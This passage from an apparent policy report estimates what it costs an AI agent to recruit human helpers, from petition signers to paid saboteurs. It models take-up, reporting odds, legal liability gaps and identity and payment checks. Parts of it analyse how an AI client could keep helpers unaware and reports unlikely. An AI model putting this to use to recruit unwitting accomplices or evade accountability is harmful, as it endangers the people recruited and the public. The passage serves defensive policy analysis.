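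The weakness also matters less to a client with a smaller job. Petersson told Lichtenberg that an agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Another of the company's agents had just lost track of several orders from about 25 journalists, then bought everything the night before the items were due. Running a shop with three employees means handling a steady stream of small demands for months, whereas a client who wants one parcel collected has to manage only one person for an afternoon and can give that person its full attention.

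## Cost per helper across the cases

One effective helper costs from a cent to several thousand euros, depending on the request. The table sorts the cases by how much the client asks of the helper. Amounts are in their original currencies, and a pound is worth about $1.33.

| Task | Pay | Take-up and completion | Cost per effective helper | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lawful act: signing a petition | £1.40 for listening | A conversation adds 13 to 20 signers per 100 people | £6 to £16 per extra signature | No test with an unpaid audience |
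| Small lawful act: giving up part of a £1 bonus | £2 for listening | AI won 6 more donors per 100 people than canvassers did | Up to £35 per extra donor | Donors gave away a bonus, not their own money |
| Small lawful act: 10 to 30 minutes of online work | $2 to $8 | Clients pay only for finished work | $3 to $11 | Unknown share of workers who use a chatbot |
| Small lawful act: errand through RentAHuman | Median offer $25 | Median of 29 applicants, completion unknown | $12 to $83 | No count of failed errands |
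| Sustained work: attending an AI's event | None | 23 people came | 2.4 to 8.3 agent-hours | Unusually friendly audience |
| Sustained work: a shift in a shop | $22 to $24 an hour | Over 100 applicants, one employee on time for 6 of 23 shifts | $176 to $675 per punctual shift | One shop, with a company behind it |
| Minor wrongdoing: running an unknown program | 1 cent to $1 | 13% to 35% of viewers | 1 cent to $1 | Prices from 2010 |
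| Minor wrongdoing: passing on card details | 5 cents | 33% | 5 to 35 cents | Unknown number of reports |
| Minor wrongdoing: cheating for a client | Up to 50 cents | 26% to 42% | Under $1 on a platform, $9 to $14 if the client buys each conversation | Helpers knew they were in a study |
| Serious harm: sabotage | About €1,000 per participant in one case | 81% of known plots went ahead, refusals unknown | €1,300 to €6,000 | Refusals, and recruits who got away |

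This comparison excludes the estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter because someone who changes their mind has not yet done anything for the client.

Two entries rely on new calculations. If talking to a canvasser did not make people less likely to give, the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment won at least six extra donors per hundred conversations. At £2.07 per conversation, each extra donor cost at most about £35. The lower figure for sabotage assumes that an AI does the recruiting and spends €3 on each person it approaches. The share of people who agree and deliver is a guess. If it is one in a hundred, finding a helper costs €300, and €1,000 in pay brings the total to €1,300. If it is one in a thousand, the total is €4,000.

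The cost formula shows where the money goes:

C = (a + c + rL)/(pq) + v/q + w

As before, a stands for attention, c for conversation, rL for reports, p for take-up, q for completion, v for checking and w for pay.

| Kind of task | Largest part of the cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Small lawful act, when the client buys an audience | Attention, a/(pq) | About 97% for petitions |
| Small lawful act, on a work platform | Pay and the platform's fee, w | About 97% for a median errand |
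| Sustained work | Pay for shifts that went badly, because q is low | 74% at the shop |
| Minor wrongdoing | Possible reports, rL/(pq) | 86%, if 1% of people report and each report costs $10 |
| Serious harm | Finding recruits, and the ones who fail | 76% to 83% with a human recruiter |

AI has cut the cost of conversation more than any other cost, but that cost matters much only in the last row, where a human recruiter may spend weeks on each person. AI could save the most in that case, which also has the weakest evidence.

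### Two readings of the same prices

Mehta and Deshkumar hold that most of the difficulty of recruiting accomplices has gone, because software can now find them directly through a public marketplace. Security planners have long assumed that attackers must look for accomplices on criminal forums, in encrypted chats or among personal contacts, which is slow and hard to automate. Mehta and Deshkumar compare the marketplace to services that pay people to solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, for as little as $1 per thousand puzzles.

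Application counts on RentAHuman support this view. The listing for help with login codes drew 79 applicants, one for posing as somebody else at work drew 72, and one for creating accounts in bulk drew 87. All three are well above the median of 29.

The comparison with puzzle services doesn't hold for price, because a $25 errand costs 25,000 times as much as a puzzle. Marketplaces have made people easier to find, but an hour of someone's time is still far from free.

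On the second reading, AI has made talk and search cheaper, but not attention, reliability or the willingness to do harm. In the petition experiments, all eight persuasion strategies worked, with effects in a fairly narrow range, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. Chen and colleagues call the need for people to opt in a "fundamental difficulty" for AI persuasion. The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts is evidence about reliability, and the helpers who refused to cheat are evidence about the willingness to do harm.

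Reaching people is expensive on Facebook, where they are looking at something else, and almost free on a site where they are looking for work, so the two sides disagree less about the cost of attention than they seem to. They mainly disagree about what happens after somebody applies for a questionable task. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the 79 applicants as available labour, but applying is free and some of them may not have understood the request. Others might have dropped out on learning more, as one recruit did in the second London arson case.

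A client who needs only one helper can tolerate many dropouts. If each of 79 applicants independently had just a 1% chance of following through, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one did. The first reading is therefore hard to refute when the client needs a single helper, but the second is more convincing when the client needs fifty, or needs the same one every morning.

The first reading also depends on the marketplaces lasting. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched three sites of this kind on 31 May and found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August the two smaller sites had four open postings between them. Clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings that offered an actual task, though YeckehZaare does not count those as failures, since a client can cancel for many reasons. (These are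 the same 779 listings that iProfesional described in October.)

For now, the open market for AI clients is mostly one website. If that site began to vet clients strictly, agents could still try ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an agent can hire people there once its user has given it a login and card details.

### How many helpers a budget buys

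If each helper costs C, a budget of B can recruit about B/C helpers, so $1,000 at $27 each recruits 37. This assumes every helper costs the same, but the keenest people usually sign up first, and a client who needs more people at the same time has to raise the pay for all of them.

The labour supply figures from the earlier sections show how much this could matter. Suppose N people accept a task at pay w, with N = kw^ε, where k is a constant and ε is the elasticity. The total bill is wN. Solving for N shows that the number of people a budget can hire at once is proportional to

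B^(ε/(1+ε))

The elasticity was about 0.1 for ordinary tasks on Mechanical Turk and about 0.9 for running the unknown program. The table starts from 37 helpers for $1,000 and treats the whole cost as pay.

| Budget | Constant cost | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 37 helpers | 37 helpers | 37 helpers |
| $10,000 | 370 helpers | 110 helpers | 46 helpers |
| Average cost at $10,000 | $27 | $91 | $217 |

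A client who can wait avoids most of this increase, unless there is nobody left to ask. Prolific has enough people to supply 37 survey answers, but a client may be unable to find a sixth person for an errand in a city with five active RentAHuman workers, whatever the offer.

Cost per helper can also fall with scale, because some work is done only once. The AI Village agents had used most of their hours by the time they gave up looking for a venue, and a second event in the same park would not need those hours.

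### The chance of a report

More helpers also mean more people who could report the client. If each of n helpers independently makes a report with probability r, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 1%, this is about 10% for ten helpers, 31% for the 37 helpers that $1,000 pays for, and 63% for a hundred.

People who decline to help can also make a report. If the client reaches ten people for each helper it recruits, as in the $27 example, recruiting 37 helpers means reaching 370 people, with a 98% chance of a report. With $100, the client reaches about 30 people, and the chance of a report is 26%. A small spending cap therefore makes a report less likely as well as limiting what the client can do.

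The 1% is only an illustration, and r has not been measured directly. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated a related number, the chance that one member of a conspiracy gives it away in a given year. The estimates come from three exposed scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the yearly chance per person from that. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 250 in a million.

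At those rates, a hundred helpers would pose little danger to a client. But Grimes deliberately chose large numbers of insiders, such as all 30,000 employees of the NSA, which lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leaks. Grimes counted 500 insiders at the FBI, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 insiders, the same method gives a leak rate of about 0.44% per person per year.

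| Chance of a report per helper | 10 helpers | 100 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% a year (Grimes, lowest) | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 0.025% a year (Grimes, highest) | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 0.44% a year (FBI case with 28 insiders) | 4% | 35% |
| 1% (illustration) | 10% | 63% |

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects to using these cases at all, because there are only three and all of them came to light. Such a sample cannot include secrets that people have kept, so the true rate could be lower than Grimes's estimates. Counting whole institutions has the opposite effect and lowers the estimates, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

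Hagen also discusses an argument by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators. The FBI whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, revealed misconduct by others in the laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through a job at the Public Health Service. An AI client may likewise be more likely to be exposed by a helper's flatmate, or by a moderator who reads the listing, than by the helper, in which case the n in the formula would be too small.

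Grimes's mathematics also drew criticism. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, showed that the model goes wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, addresses this by adding up the risk year by year. The error does not affect groups of a fixed size, so the figures in the table still hold. Little Atoms, an online magazine, questions whether the chance of a leak stays constant. For an errand it probably doesn't, since someone alarmed by a request is most likely to report it that day.

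A government employee who exposes a secret programme may lose their career, while a platform worker may be able to report a listing with a click. A 1% chance of a report therefore seems more realistic than Grimes's rates for an openly criminal request. For a harmless errand, the chance should be close to zero.

### Reporting what looks wrong

People report only what they recognise as wrong, and an errand can look innocent even when its purpose is not. Dentith similarly points out that some participants in a conspiracy may not realise they are conspiring. Even open publication may not stop wrongdoing. The Tuskegee researchers described their work in medical journals, yet by Grimes's count it continued for 25 years after it had become unethical.

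Helpers who see the same request tend to react in the same way, which lowers the chance that at least one of them reports it. Suppose a request has a one-in-five chance of looking suspicious, and 5% of helpers report it if it does, but otherwise nobody does. The average chance per helper is then 1%. With a hundred helpers, the chance of at least one report is only about 20%, compared with 63% if each helper independently had a 1% chance of reporting.

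The objection is weakest for serious harm. Four of the five men in the London warehouse case did not know the purpose of the fire beforehand, but anyone who sets a fire knows they are doing so. A helper may also learn from the news what an errand was for and report it.

A report hurts the client only if somebody acts on it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters over about five years to superiors at the FBI, who ignored them. In the formula, this makes L small even when r is large. For an AI client, L depends heavily on whether anyone can identify the person or company behind the account and hold them responsible.

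### Legal responsibility

In English law, someone who intentionally helps or encourages a crime can face trial as if they had committed it. Very little encouragement is needed. In a 1997 case, the court suggested that it would be enough for a man to say "oh goody" when somebody tells him they plan to kill his wife.

An AI agent can easily produce such words, but Krook explains that it cannot be guilty of anything because it has no legal personality and, in law, no mind that could form an intention. Its user is normally guilty only if they had the intent the offence requires, and the helper's guilt probably depends on what they knew. So if an agent with a lawful goal organises a crime by itself, using people who don't understand what they are part of, there may be nobody responsible.

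Such a gap means a client benefits when a helper doesn't know that a task is criminal. A helper who knows may refuse, report it or want extra pay for the risk of prison.

Krook proposes strict liability (liability without proof of intent) for both users and helpers when the risk is common knowledge. Making helpers liable would also raise the price of legitimate errands. A worker who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,000 penalty would want at least $5 more per job. RentAHuman's 18% fee would bring the increase to $5.90, about a fifth of the $30.50 cost of a median errand.

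Making users liable seems better targeted, because it raises L for the person who gave the agent its goal without changing the worker's pay. But it has no effect in another of Krook's scenarios, where the user is anonymous.

Civil law is unsettled too. According to a JURIST commentary, an agent can neither make a contract nor be sued, so it is unclear who the other party to the contract is when an agent hires someone. RentAHuman's terms partly settle this by making the client responsible for what its agent does and for paying the people it recruits, according to Clubic. That should reassure workers and make them more likely to accept jobs, provided they can find the client when something goes wrong.

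It is also unclear whether the workers are employees. According to JURIST, the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment, but courts disagree even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage. In January 2026, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers.

A minimum wage would mainly raise the cost of the cheapest errands. An hour's work at $10 now costs a RentAHuman client $11.80. At San Francisco's minimum of $19.61 an hour, it would cost $23.14. The median offer of $25 would already meet that minimum for any job shorter than about 76 minutes.

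### Identity checks and payment rules

On RentAHuman, workers have to supply much of the proof themselves. In 31% of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare studied, the client asked for something that identified the individual worker, and in 24% the client required the worker to use or verify an account on another service. Such demands can make checking cheaper for the client, but they may put off workers who value their privacy. Clients labelled as agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75% of their listings, compared with 55% for clients labelled as human. However, the agent and bot listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

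Workers know much less about their clients, and checking clients' identities would do more to make improper requests expensive. In the earlier example with card details, each report cost the client an account worth $10, which added about 30 cents per helper. If identity checks made bans permanent, and permanent access to the site were worth $1,000 to the client, the same 1% chance of a report would add about $30 per helper, while the helper's pay would still be 5 cents.

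This works only if the verified person is the real client. Mehta and Deshkumar found that clients offered a median of $13 for accounts. If a banned account can be replaced for about that much, L is closer to $13 than to $1,000.

Payment is a second way to trace a client. An agent that pays by card normally has to get the card from a person or company, which gives investigators a name to start from and lets the card's owner or the bank block the agent's payments.

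Payment rules have little effect on a client whose helpers work for free or spend their own money, as some of AI Village's supporters offered to do.
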